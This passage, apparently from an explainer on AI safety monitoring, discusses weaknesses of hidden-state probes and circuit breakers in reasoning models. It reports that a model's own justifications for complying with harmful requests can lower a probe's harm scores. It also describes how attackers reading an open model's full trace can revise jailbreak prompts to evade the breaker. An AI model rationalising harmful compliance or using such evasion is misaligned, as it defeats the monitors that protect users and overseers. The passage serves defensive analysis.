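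A probe may also be less reliable inside a reasoning trace. In Yong and Bach's experiments, the sentences in which a model justified complying with a harmful request also lowered the perceived harmfulness in its hidden states. A probe that relied on the same information could therefore give its lowest scores just after those sentences. A running average would still reflect some of the earlier, higher scores, but only for a few dozen tokens at the settings Anthropic describes.

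Attackers can also adapt more easily when they can see the reasoning trace. On Claude, they get a summary or nothing, so they can't easily tell which sentence tripped the circuit breaker. With an open model, they can read the whole trace and revise the prompt accordingly. A breaker that survives attacks on a hosted model could therefore fail on a downloadable one, even with the same detector and threshold.
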